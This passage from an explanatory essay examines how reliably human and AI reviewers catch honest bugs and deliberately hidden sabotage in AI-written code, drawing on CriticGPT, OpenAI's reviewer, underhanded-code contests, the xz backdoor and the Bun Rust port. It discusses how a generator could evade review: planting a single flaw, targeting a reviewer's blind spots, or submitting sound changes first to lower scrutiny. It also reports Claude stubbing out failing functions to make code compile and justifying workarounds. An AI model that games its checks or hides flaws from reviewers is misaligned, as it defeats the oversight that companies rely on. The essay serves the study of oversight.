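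The results on deception are mixed. The training that makes honest work clearer also makes the prover better at deceiving. The verifiers became harder to fool, and larger ones resisted better than smaller ones. But a verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power was too weak for the training to work, and one as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. People got worse at judging the sneaky solutions as training went on, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study had design flaws.

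The method also needs training solutions that are labelled right or wrong. Known answers provide these labels for mathematics problems, but code with concealed harm has none unless researchers plant the harm themselves. Nobody knows how well a verifier trained on planted flaws would detect those a generator introduced.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the tax might come from making one model both solve the problem and explain it. Kim and Lee instead trained one model only to solve problems correctly, and then trained another to translate its solutions into a form that a smaller verifier could check. Accuracy on the test problems was 57.0% before translation and 56.9% after, so the tax almost disappeared on this test. A single model trained in a way similar to the original method scored 22.3%. But the models were small, and the single model may have scored so low partly because it had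 no room to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee also did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

A translator could rewrite the payroll program in plain code, but the company would then have two programs. If the company reads the plain version and runs the original, it still needs a proof that both do the same thing, because the theft may exist only in the original. It would do better to run the plain version, which people have checked.

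## How much reviewers catch in honest code and in code that hides harm

Most code arrives without a proof, so somebody still has to read it or run it. Christiano and Wentworth disagreed about how often reviewers catch deliberate harm. Researchers have measured how well reviewers find honest mistakes in experiments and in everyday code review. There is less evidence about concealed harm, and it comes mostly from contests, a classroom exercise and a few real attacks.

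### A critic against paid reviewers

OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point out problems in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) compared it with contractors from the group that rated ChatGPT's answers. The contractors reported a median of five years' Python experience. They could run the code and look things up, and typically spent about fifty minutes on a review.

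In one of the paper's examples, a user wants a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's location begins with "/safedir". CriticGPT writes that files in a folder with a similar name would also pass. Anyone can confirm this by trying to open a file in /safedir-old.

The comparison used two sets of bugs. For the first, contractors added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code and tried to choose ones that an AI critic missed at least once in three attempts. The second set contained mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself and an earlier rater had noticed.

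CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, even though the people who inserted them had tried to get them past an AI critic. Raters who didn't know who had written each review preferred CriticGPT's more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, and preferred AI reviews 63% of the time on ChatGPT's own mistakes. The second set gave human reviewers an advantage, because a person had already caught every bug in it.

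McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that these contractors were not the best reviewers available. They thought the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know particular Python libraries.

CriticGPT also reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did. Critics that made more claims caught more real bugs but also invented more. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote much more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and their reviews contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. They often deleted its comments and seldom added their own, so they mainly filtered what it reported, which is roughly the division of labour that Christiano had in mind.

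McAleese and colleagues then ran CriticGPT on answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When it flagged a problem, a reviewer who saw its report agreed in 24% of cases that the problem made the answer substantially worse. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without any report, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The comparison favors CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged.

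The code in these tests was short, and there were no other files to consult. McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread across many lines. Models have improved a lot since then, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

### When a comment is worth making

A reviewer that engineers use every day has to be worth their time. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer that OpenAI runs on every proposed change to its own code. By October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. They wanted it to make the comments that maximise this sum:

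*P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm*

Suppose a bug would take ten hours to fix later, checking the comment takes half an hour, and a false alarm wastes another hour. If *p* is the chance that the comment is correct, the expected saving in hours is 10*p* − 0.5 − (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above about 14%. A comment about a spelling mistake in someone's private notes can lose time even if it is certainly correct, because fixing the mistake saves less time than reading the comment takes.

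OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision, because engineers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. That is sensible for ordinary bugs. But suppose the flaw is sabotage that would take 10,000 hours to repair. If the other figures in the formula stay the same, a comment is worth making when its chance of being correct is above 0.015%, or about one in 6,700. Engineers would then spend thousands of hours on false alarms for each real case, and few people would put up with that, even if it is worthwhile by the formula. A reviewer tuned to keep engineers happy will therefore not flag code that has only a small chance of being sabotage, unless its owners set a different threshold for code where sabotage would do great damage.

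OpenAI's reviewer can at least be steered this way. Developers can ask it for only the most certain and serious problems or for every possible finding, and can set different rules for different parts of a codebase. Trębacz and colleagues put recall first for the automated checks that OpenAI uses while training its code generators, since no engineer has to read the false alarms. Those checks can also use extra information about what the task required, whereas a reviewer of real changes often has to guess what the author wanted.

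### What the reviewer can see

Earlier automated reviewers usually saw only the changed lines and perhaps a few lines around them. With only this context, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. It caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when Trębacz and colleagues let it read the whole codebase and run code.

Settings that raise recall usually lower precision, so an improvement in both is a real gain. For example, suppose a change to the payroll program adds a payment and calls a function named "check_approved". A reviewer who sees only the change has to guess whether the function really checks the list of approved accounts. If she guesses that it does, she may miss a theft, and if she guesses that it doesn't, she may raise a false alarm. She doesn't have to guess if she can open the function and read it.

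Training the model specifically for review made incorrect and unimportant comments even rarer. Experienced engineers judged the comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. Trębacz (2025) explained in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that the engineers found it hard to tell whether a comment was right when the code was not their own. She had trouble even with her own code. Several times she thought a comment was wrong and discovered only after an hour of digging that it was right.

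Her experience bears on Christiano's main argument, that people can usually confirm a flaw easily once somebody has reported it. Some ordinary bugs take their own author an hour to confirm. Finding them might have taken far longer, but a hurried engineer could have dismissed the comment in the first five minutes. A report that included an input triggering the bug would have saved her most of the hour.

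### Comments that lead to changes

OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that its Codex agent wrote entirely by itself. Authors altered the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people.

The 36% is the share of AI-written changes that got a comment. It can't be used to calculate recall, because nobody counted the flaws in the other 64%. The 46% is the share of comments that led authors to alter the code. It only approximates precision, because an author may accept a harmless suggestion to avoid an argument, or ignore a correct comment because the bug hardly matters. If every flagged change had exactly one comment, authors would have altered about 17% of all the AI-written changes, but a change can have several comments.

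Authors act on fewer comments about AI-written code, possibly because the reviewer makes more mistakes on it, because people care less about code they didn't write, or because they give Codex less important jobs. Trębacz and colleagues take the figures as a sign that the reviewer is similarly effective on AI-written and human-written code. They watch the comparison closely because Codex and its reviewer are the same underlying model, which might learn to write code that gets past its own checks.

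In daily use, more than 80% of the reactions to the reviewer's comments were positive, and fewer accepted changes needed a bug fix afterwards. Trębacz also said in her talk that some people had begun to rely on the reviewer and might take its approval to mean that code is safe to release. If they read code less carefully, a better reviewer might not reduce the number of undetected flaws in a company's code.

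### Recall on bugs that somebody already knew about

Trębacz and colleagues also measured how much effort reviewing takes. They gathered serious problems that an earlier version of the reviewer had found and the code's authors had confirmed. Then they gave the newer reviewer different budgets of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and counted how many of these problems it found.

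The reviewer found a large share of the known problems even with a small fraction of the tokens the generator had used. A larger token budget mostly reduced false alarms. This is good evidence that checking ordinary code can take fewer tokens than writing it. Trębacz and colleagues explain that a few well-aimed checks are usually enough to show that a change is wrong, while writing a correct change often takes a broad search. But the reviewer consistently found more of the known problems in code written by people than in code written by Codex, and smaller budgets reduced its performance more on Codex's code.

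Trębacz and colleagues point out that a test like this contains only problems that somebody has already identified. Suppose a codebase has 100 serious flaws, an earlier reviewer found 40 of them, and a new reviewer finds 36 of those 40. The new reviewer scores 90% on the test, however many of the other 60 flaws it finds. Its true recall is 90% if it finds 54 of them, but 39% if it finds only 3.

A second reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, putting the fish back, and counting how many in a second catch have marks. The same method works for flaws if two reviewers find them independently. Multiplying the number each reviewer found and dividing by the number both found gives the estimated total. In the bad case above, that is 40 × 39 / 36, or about 43 flaws, when the true number is 100. The estimate is far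 too low because the two reviewers find mostly the same flaws and miss mostly the same ones.

Leike's planted flaws avoid this problem, but they measure recall only for the kinds of flaw that people think to plant. CriticGPT's testers also found that inserted bugs differ quite a lot from the ones models produce naturally.

### Writing flawed code and recognising it

Blain and Noiseux, whose study found the 1,055 solver-proven flaws, also tested whether models recognise flaws in their own code. Their tool flagged at least one vulnerability in 55.8% of the 3,500 pieces of code that seven models wrote. When shown their own flawed code, the models called it vulnerable 78.7% of the time. They conclude that models can recognise such flaws but write them anyway.

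The two percentages can't be compared because they have different denominators. The 55.8% is a share of all the code that the seven models wrote. The 78.7% is 70 out of 89 pieces that the solver had already marked as flawed, taken from a separate set of 250 written by five models. A model that called everything vulnerable would score 100% on the second measure, and one model called all 17 of its pieces vulnerable. Blain and Noiseux gave the models no sound code to review, so their test can't distinguish a good reviewer from one that calls everything vulnerable.

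The smaller collection allows a fairer comparison. The solver reported proven flaws in 90 of the 250 pieces, or 36%. One review failed for technical reasons, and the models missed 19 of the other 89. Correctly fixing every piece that the models recognised as vulnerable would have cut the share with proven flaws from 36% to 8%. That would be a large improvement, as long as the models didn't also flag most of the sound code.

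Warning the models helped much less. When Blain and Noiseux told them to follow good security practice while writing, the share of flagged code in this collection fell only from 64.8% to 60.8%. A separate review may therefore catch flaws that careful instructions don't prevent. However, some of the proven flaws depend on assuming 32-bit arithmetic, so a model that called such code safe may have been right about the machine it would run on. Blain and Noiseux also tested six conventional code-checking tools, which together caught only two of the 90, and the same doubt applies to that result.

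People also review better when they know what to look for. In an online experiment, 146 participants, most of them software developers, reviewed code that failed to check its input properly. A prompt about the problem helped, but many participants still missed it. They did much better when the code made it easy to see how somebody could attack it.

### Flaws that earlier checks had missed

In 2024 McAleese and colleagues did not think CriticGPT found bugs well enough to change the state of computer security, but they warned that a much better critic would also help attackers who had access to a program's source code. Later that year Google announced that its Big Sleep agent had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, that existing automated tests had missed. In 2026 AI companies reported finding many more flaws in established software.

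These discoveries partly avoid the known-bug problem, because nobody had listed the flaws beforehand, and they show that AI reviewers can find flaws that earlier reviewers had not found.

A count of discoveries doesn't measure recall, the share of all flaws that were found. If an AI system finds 50 previously unknown flaws in a browser, the browser may have had 55 or 5,000. The count also leaves out the false reports that people had to sift through. Nearly all of the flaws counted are honest mistakes, so finding them doesn't show how well the system would catch flaws that a generator had deliberately hidden.

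### Programs that look innocent

Programmers have practised this kind of disguise for fun since at least 2004, when a contest asked for a vote-counting program that miscounts on election day. That contest inspired Scott Craver, a professor at Binghamton University, to start the Underhanded C Contest in 2005. Entrants write a short C program that does a simple job while secretly doing some harm. The main aim, according to the contest's rules (Underhanded C Contest, 2014), is to write source code that "easily passes visual inspection by other programmers".

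The 2015 contest was about a program for nuclear inspections. The program had to compare a radiation reading from a warhead with a reference reading and report whether they matched. Entrants had to make the program report a match for a fake warhead without making it fail in ordinary use.

*Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) reported more than 40 entries, all of high quality. About a third used the same trick, and most of those did not make the shortlist. Some relied on an oversight that a careful C programmer would probably notice, and others worked only in contrived conditions. The judges found even some runners-up suspicious because their code was more complicated than the job required.

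These results support both sides. Good programmers often failed to hide harm well, even in a task of their own choosing, and many of them thought of the same trick, so a reviewer who knew it would have caught a large share of the entries. Craver could also explain most of the runners-up in a few paragraphs, which fits Christiano's impression that laypeople can recognise the attacks once someone points them out. But the judges knew that every entry was malicious. Even so, after the 2008 contest, which had more than 100 entries, the organiser of the Underhanded C Contest wrote that it "wasn't easy" to work out what they secretly did.

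People disagree about how easily a reviewer would catch the entries without that knowledge. In an online debate about AI oversight, one participant recalled that decent software engineers could catch almost all of them with testing, syntax highlighting and basic compiler warnings. Another replied that in his experience such mistakes in C often get past these tools. After looking at the 2008 winners, he thought he would need quite a while to work out what they did, or whether they were suspicious at all.

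The first participant answered that testing would easily expose the 2008 trick, and that causing one particular outcome with a hidden bug is much harder than hiding a bug. The unrealistic entries in 2015 support this. He also thought that companies already cope reasonably well with dishonest employees by checking their work and dismissing those they catch. That comparison fits an AI system that people would stop using after the first proven sabotage, but it fits less well if the developers try to train the behaviour away, since, as the other participant objected, they may only teach the system to hide it better.

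Wheeler (2020), in *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*, tested some simple defences on the published entries to the 2004 vote-counting contest. He considered tools that reformat code, editors that colour it, and programs that warn about common mistakes, and concluded that a small set of simple measures could significantly reduce the risk. But he chose the measures after studying how these entries worked and then tested them on the same entries, so he has not shown that they would work on new ones. The entrants had also not been trying to get past these defences.

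Other details in Wheeler's report are less reassuring. He opened one deceptive program in an editor with syntax highlighting and did not notice the clue in the colours. Many winners of a similar cryptography contest exploited weaknesses so technical that, in his view, only specialists could review such code properly. But he left out code that is plainly hard to read, since a reviewer can distrust it for that reason alone. To deceive a reviewer who applies this rule, a generator has to write code that seems clear.

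Contests are also limited as evidence because people remember the winners, which are the best disguises out of dozens, and no judge reviewed them mixed in with honest programs. A contest can therefore show what kinds of disguise are possible, but not what share of harmful programs reviewers catch or how often they wrongly flag honest ones. Craver concludes in the Underhanded C Contest's *FAQ* that software needs more code review, not less.

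### Rigged voting machines in a classroom

A graduate computer security course at Rice University came closer to measuring how much reviewers catch. In 2003, pairs of students had two weeks to rig a simple electronic voting program of about 2,000 lines without leaving obvious signs. Each pair then had one week to find the sabotage in two programs that classmates had rigged.

Two pairs examined each program. At least one pair found the sabotage in every case but one, and both found it about two-thirds of the time. On average, then, a pair found the sabotage a little over 80% of the time.

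The pairs also seem to have missed different pieces of sabotage. If each pair had an independent 82% chance of finding each piece, both would find it 67% of the time and both would miss it 3% of the time, which is close to what happened. A second pair of people therefore caught most of what the first missed.

This exercise is some of the best evidence that detecting harm is easier than disguising it. The reviewing students had about a quarter as much time for each program as the students who had rigged it, and they had other courses. But they had several advantages that a reviewer of AI-written code would lack. They had worked with the original version and could remember roughly what it looked like, though the rules barred them from comparing the two. The program was short and clearly written. They also knew that every program contained sabotage, so they had no reason to stop looking early,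 and nobody counted their false alarms.

Some pairs noticed suspicious code but misunderstood what it did. Leike would count these cases as successes, since a reviewer could still reject the code on suspicion. The organizers concluded, more pessimistically, that sabotage is easy to add and hard for auditors to find. They had elections in mind, where 80% recall is not reassuring because a single missed piece of sabotage could change the result.

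### A backdoor that slowed down logins

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer, noticed that remote logins to some of his Linux machines were using a lot of processing power. A tool that checks how programs use memory had also been reporting errors. He traced both to xz, a small compression package that many Linux systems include. Freund (2024), *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that somebody had put a backdoor into the package itself, probably to allow unauthorised access through the login program.

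The harmful material came through the account of someone who could approve changes to the project. One part was only in the packaged release files, so a volunteer who read every change to the public source code would not have seen it. The rest was disguised in the public files. The backdoor therefore passed what review the project had, but the case is better evidence about who controlled the review and which files reviewers would look at than about the reviewers' skill.

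Freund noticed the backdoor through its effects. In his test, a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. The attacker had released a new version that worked around the memory errors, which could have removed one of the clues. When Freund found the backdoor, few Linux distributions had adopted the affected versions, mostly in test releases. If the backdoor had run faster, it could have reached far more machines before anyone noticed.

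An earlier attack on Linux also failed for a reason other than careful reading. Wheeler recounts that in 2003 somebody tried to slip into the Linux kernel a harmful change that differed from harmless code by one character. Developers discovered it because it had not come through the proper channels. In both cases the attacker had to control how the program behaved and how the change entered the project, as well as the text of the code, which gave the defenders more chances to notice something.

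Both attacks failed, however. Nobody knows how many backdoors remain undiscovered, so nobody can estimate from such cases how often attackers succeed. This is a more serious form of the known-bug problem, because attackers try to keep their flaws hidden.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

A better test would use real code changes, some with deliberately added harm, and reviewers who don't know which changes are harmful. Researchers could collect 2,000 changes from working software and have skilled programmers and AI systems hide harm in 200 of them. Each harmful change would need a specific effect, such as sending a payment to an outside account under a certain condition, and the altered program would still have to pass its usual tests. The researchers would keep the input that triggers each effect so they could confirm that the harm works.

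People alone, AI reviewers alone and people with AI critics would then review the same changes under the same limit on false alarms, such as rejecting no more than 5% of the sound changes, or 90 of the 1,800. A reviewer that stayed within that limit and caught 160 of the 200 harmful changes would have a recall of 80% and a precision of at least 64%. Precision would be far lower in real use, where sabotage is much rarer than one change in ten.

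The reviewers would also need some way to ask the author about the code. Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013) describes how Ka-Ping Yee and David Wagner handled this when they planted a bug in a voting program. They told reviewers that a marked stretch of 100 lines contained at least one bug and warned them not to trust the programmers. But the programmers promised to answer truthfully any question whose answer a reviewer could check independently, such as how a feature of the programming language works. This saved time without giving away the bug. A new experiment could keep the rule about questions but couldn't tell reviewers where to look, because a reviewer of AI-written code gets no such help.

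The most important step would be to vary the time spent on both disguise and review. Disguises might take one, ten or a hundred hours to prepare, and researchers could measure how many hours of review it takes to catch 90% of the harm at each level. If three hours of review are enough against ten hours of disguise, and thirty against a hundred, detecting harm is easier than disguising it for changes of this kind. If a hundred hours of disguise require a thousand hours of review, Wentworth's pessimism is closer to the truth, however much harm reviewers catch in easy cases. For AI systems, tokens or computing costs could replace hours.

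Even if reviewers caught all 200 harmful changes, their true miss rate could still be as high as 1.5%, because reviewers who miss 1.5% of such changes would catch 200 in a row about 5% of the time (0.985^200). To lower that limit to 0.1%, they would have to catch about 3,000 in a row.

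## From one change to a million lines

Reviewers in most of these tests judged a single change or a small program. A company that relies on AI-written code needs to know what a good record on single changes implies for a whole codebase.

Suppose a generator writes a million lines and submits them as 5,000 changes of 200 lines each. An AI reviewer catches 90% of the flawed changes and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. Almost all the changes are sound, so it raises about 250 false alarms. If an engineer needs 15 minutes to dismiss each one, she spends 62.5 hours on them. Reading all million lines at 300 lines an hour would take her more than 3,300 hours, so the reviewer cuts her work by about 98%.

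A single flaw has a 10% chance of getting past the reviewer. Suppose the code contains ten flaws, each in a different change, and the reviewer catches or misses each one independently. The chance that it misses all ten is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. But the chance that it catches all ten is only 0.9^10, or about 35%, so at least one flaw gets through about 65% of the time.

| Flaws in the code | Reviewer catches at least one | At least one gets through |
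|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 99% | 19% |
| 5 | 99.999% | 41% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 65% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 99.5% |

### Catching the author and securing the code

A reviewer can be very good at exposing an untrustworthy generator and still be poor at making its code safe. If the company would stop using a generator after one proven act of sabotage, each extra flaw makes the generator more likely to be removed. But each extra flaw also adds another chance of disaster, which matters when the company needs code without any harm in it.

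Exposing the generator also requires someone to recognise a flaw as deliberate. Suppose the code contains 100 honest mistakes and ten planted flaws, all in different changes. The reviewer flags about 90 of the mistakes, nine of the planted flaws and 245 changes with no flaw. Engineers then have about 344 reports to check, and if they fix the nine planted flaws as ordinary bugs, the company will keep trusting the generator.

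A generator that accounted for these odds would plant one flaw instead of ten. The 90% chance of discovery might deter it, unless one success were worth the risk.

Catching the generator doesn't make its code safe either. After finding nine planted flaws, the company can't tell whether there is a tenth. It can throw away everything the generator wrote or review it all again by other methods, and both are expensive if the program is already in use.

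### When reviewers miss the same flaws

The figures for ten flaws depend heavily on the misses being independent. Suppose instead that flaws come in ten equally common kinds, and the reviewer always catches nine kinds and never the tenth. Its recall is still 90%. If a generator picks one kind at random and plants ten flaws of that kind, the reviewer has a 90% chance of catching all ten and a 10% chance of catching none.

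The chance that at least one flaw gets through has fallen from 65% to 10%, which is better for the code. But the chance of catching none has risen from one in ten billion to one in ten, so the author is much less likely to be exposed. If the generator can identify the kind of flaw the reviewer misses, it can get all ten through every time.

A second reviewer with the same error rates helps if its errors are independent. Each flaw then gets past both reviewers 1% of the time, and at least one of ten flaws gets through about 10% of the time. False alarms nearly double, to about 490, and take 122 hours to dismiss. If the second reviewer has the same blind spot as the first, it catches no additional flaws. Knowing each reviewer's recall isn't enough to tell these cases apart, so the company also has to know how often both miss the same flaw.

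### Checking a program in parts

The calculation also assumes that each flaw sits inside one change, where a reviewer can see it. How often that is true depends on the program's design.

Engineers usually divide a large program into parts and give each part an interface, which specifies what requests other parts can make and how it must respond. The payroll program might have one part that calculates pay, one that keeps the list of approved accounts and one that makes payments. A reviewer can check, without reading the tax rules, that the payment part pays only accounts on the list. If she also confirms that only two named managers can change the list, she knows that no mistake in the tax rules can send money to an unapproved account.

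That conclusion holds only if the parts can't bypass their interfaces. In many programs, any part can alter another part's data or open its own network connection. Isolating the parts prevents this. For example, the company could run the pay calculation as a separate program with no access to the network or the list, so that it can only pass amounts to the payment part. Tests can then check that each part meets its specification on selected inputs, and a formal proof can sometimes establish this for every input.

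Some harms arise only when parts of a program interact. Suppose a change in March makes the program approve every account while the list is empty, so that new customers can try it before entering accounts. The company's own list is never empty, so the change has no effect there. In June, another change makes the program reload the list every night, which leaves the list empty for about a second. Both changes have a sensible purpose, but together they allow a payment to any account during that second.

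The reviewer of the June change would have to know about the March one. She can't compare every change with every other, because 5,000 changes form about 12.5 million pairs. She could search for all the code that uses the list, which takes longer than reading the June change but far less time than reading the whole codebase.

A precise interface would have let a reviewer reject the March change without knowing what would happen in June. If the interface had required the list part to approve only accounts on the list, the March change would have violated it. Reviewers can miss harm that arises between parts when one part relies on behavior that the other's interface doesn't clearly guarantee.

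Other harms are hard to trace to any one part of the program. One report might list employees' birthdays, another their postcodes and a third their salaries, all without names. Somebody who combined the three might work out what a particular employee earns. To prevent this, the company needs a rule covering everything the program releases, and somebody has to check the whole program against it.

### A budget for each action

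Reading a change together with everything it affects takes longer than reading the change alone, so a reviewer's recall depends on how much time the company gives her. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thinks discussions of scalable oversight often neglect this. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, he argues that the more central case is an AI system that takes very many actions, each of which people could understand if they spent long enough on it. The discussions tend to focus instead on systems whose actions are too subtle for people to understand. People don't have enough time to study every action, so the main use of better methods is to provide the same quality of oversight with less human time.

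The distinction disappears for an action so subtle that checking it would cost more than the whole AI project. But no project will spend close to its whole budget on checking one action, and the amount it spends determines how subtle a harm it can detect. Shlegeris expects much of the risk to come from early powerful systems that aren't much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a system would escape a check that used the project's entire budget, but very plausible that it would escape an ordinary one.

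This convincingly explains why reviewers might miss harm that they are able to understand. It is less reassuring about what to do, because a company that could investigate one change exhaustively would still have to know which of its 5,000 changes to choose.

A simple model in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) shows how such a budget might work. If a flaw takes κ minutes to find on average, a reviewer who searches steadily for *V* minutes has a 1 − e^(−*V*/κ) chance of finding it. Suppose κ is 30 minutes and the company has 1,000 hours of human review time. That is 12 minutes for each of the 5,000 changes, which gives a 33% chance of finding a given flaw. A 90% chance would take 69 minutes per change, or about 5,750 hours in total, and a 99% chance would take twice as long. If the generator disguises the flaw so that it takes ten times as long to find on average, 69 minutes gives only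 a 21% chance.

The company could instead have the AI reviewer read every change and have people spend the 1,000 hours on the ones it flags. They would have nearly four hours for each, which is almost always enough to confirm a real flaw. The chance of finding a given flaw would then be close to the AI reviewer's 90%, compared with 33% for people alone in the same hours. This is the kind of improvement Shlegeris wants from scalable oversight, but it leaves people no time to check the changes the AI reviewer passes.

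A reviewer's expectations also affect how thoroughly it checks. Lijo had an AI reviewer check short financial briefs, each with nine figures, against company filings. When he told it that the writer made errors a tenth as often as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The experiment didn't involve code or human reviewers, but it suggests a risk for long projects. A generator could submit thousands of sound changes first, then plant a flaw once its reviewers expect no errors.

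Shlegeris separates two ways oversight can be too slow. Throughput is too low if the company can't review enough actions for the money it spends, and latency is too high if each verdict comes too late. If ten engineers can review 100 changes a day but each change waits a week, throughput may be fine while the generator sits idle or builds more code on work that nobody has approved. Hiring more reviewers would raise throughput but might not make a difficult review any faster.

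He also thinks the best budget may change as models improve. If larger models learn more from each rating during training, developers might do better with far fewer ratings and much more time spent on each.

A reader asked Shlegeris what it means to understand one action, such as a left turn in a maze, apart from the plan it belongs to. Another commenter gave the example of a proposed code change. The reviewer would need to know what the change was for, what the tests cover and how some of the surrounding code works, and could also read the record of how the AI system produced it. Checking one change therefore includes some of the work of understanding its context, and it takes more work when a program's parts depend on each other in many ways.

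### Half a million lines in eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes an unusually large piece of AI-written code. Sumner created Bun, a tool for running and building JavaScript programs that has more than 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he is not a neutral source. In May 2026, he used Claude to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust.

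The original program had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked on it at once for 11 days and produced a single proposed change that added more than a million lines. At their fastest, the copies wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. A person reading 300 lines an hour would need more than four hours to read one minute of that output. The computing cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year to do the same work.

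Sumner's main check was Bun's existing test suite. The tests are in TypeScript, so they did not depend on the language of the program they tested. On Linux, 60,624 tests compared actual with expected results about 1.39 million times. Sumner accepted the translation only after every test had passed on every platform, and he confirmed that the tests had run.

Two other copies of Claude also reviewed every line, in separate sessions from the copy that wrote it, with instructions to look for reasons the code would fail. The Rust compiler, which rejects code with many kinds of memory error, exposed further problems for Claude to fix. Sumner read much of the new code alongside the old and checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences.

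When Sumner noticed a recurring problem, he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. At one point, Claude made the code compile by putting empty stand-ins in place of functions that had errors, and it began writing long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and he reports that the problem disappeared within hours.

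A translation is much easier to check than new code because the old program describes in detail what the new one should do. Reviewers could compare each of the 1,448 original files with its translation, which they couldn't do for a payroll program written from scratch. The comparison should also make concealed harm easier to notice, since a line that sends data to a stranger would have no counterpart in the original.

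### What Bun's tests could not show

Passing the tests showed that the new Bun behaved as specified in the cases they covered. Sumner reports that the translation caused 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and then broke, and that the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently.

In one case, the Zig code performed a step inside an assertion, a statement that checks whether something is true. Zig carried out the step every time. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from the finished product, so the step disappeared there, though versions built for debugging still worked. Because the Zig and Rust lines look alike, two reviewers from the same model could easily both miss the error. Sumner doesn't report how often one reviewer caught something that the other missed, so we can't tell from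 his account how independent they were.

Another regression came from two flaws combined. The old code had an off-by-one error that would make it use one place too many in a list, but only after Bun had stored more than eight million long filenames, which hardly any project would do. The translation left in a temporary value that lowered this limit to about 270,000. Real projects reached that number, and Bun crashed. A reviewer who saw only the temporary value would have had no reason to suspect the old error.

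The same kind of dependence can exist between programs. Sumner's *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) fixed an insecure default in how Bun checks that it has reached the right website. Bun took the site's name from a field that the application supplied, instead of from the address it was visiting. This was mainly dangerous in applications that copied the field from their users' requests, as many do when they forward web traffic. It's unclear from the release notes whether the flaw came from the translation, but someone who checked only Bun, or only one of these applications, could overlook the danger.

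Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objected to Sumner's reliance on the tests. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asked why tests that had missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be enough for a million lines of unreviewed Rust. Kelley is also an interested party, since Sumner had blamed many of Bun's bugs on the difficulty of managing memory in Zig. And "unreviewed" is fair only if reviews by AI systems don't count. But he is right that tests that missed old bugs in some part of the program could miss new ones there too. The Rust compiler partly makes up for this by ruling out many of the memory errors that the tests had missed, though not in the roughly 4% of the Rust code that Sumner says is exempt from its full checks.

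Critics also claimed that the team had altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass, according to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, but that doesn't address whether anyone altered them. When a generator can change both the code and its tests, people need to review the test changes with particular care.

After accepting the translation, the team completed 11 rounds of security review with Claude and fed random inputs to Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files. About 100 billion runs led to around 15 proposed fixes. This kind of testing is useful for finding honest mistakes, but even that many runs would almost certainly miss a trigger like the payroll program's secret reference number. Nobody has suggested that Claude hid anything in Bun.

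Writing the code was quick compared with getting it ready for release. The first stable Rust version came out on 20 August, according to the team's announcement, *Bun 1.4* (2026), 14 weeks after Sumner accepted the translation. The team also added many features in that time, so the delay doesn't show how long checking took. But the number of open changes from Bun's automated account grew from 1,277 on 9 July to 2,475 on 27 July, according to Lockwood's *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (2026).

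In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely Orosz says he thinks other teams could copy the method if they have an extremely robust set of tests and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well. Bun had both before Claude wrote any Rust. So the port is good evidence that people can direct the translation of half a million lines of code without reading all of it, but weaker evidence that they can do the same for new programs whose tests and design also come from the AI.

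### Review at a company that doubled its output

The other case from July covers ordinary work over a much longer period. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their completed changes within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 proposed changes by 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

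The study compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months. This controls for lasting differences between developers and for changes that affected everyone, but developers still chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The average developer's output rose from 21.2 to 44.3 changes a month. The study's more cautious estimate is that AI increased output by about 46%.

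Compared with early 2025, the company made 3.1 times as many changes but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to handle, and the changes were larger.

| | Before | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that an AI system reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
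| Median size of a change | 35 lines | 61 lines |

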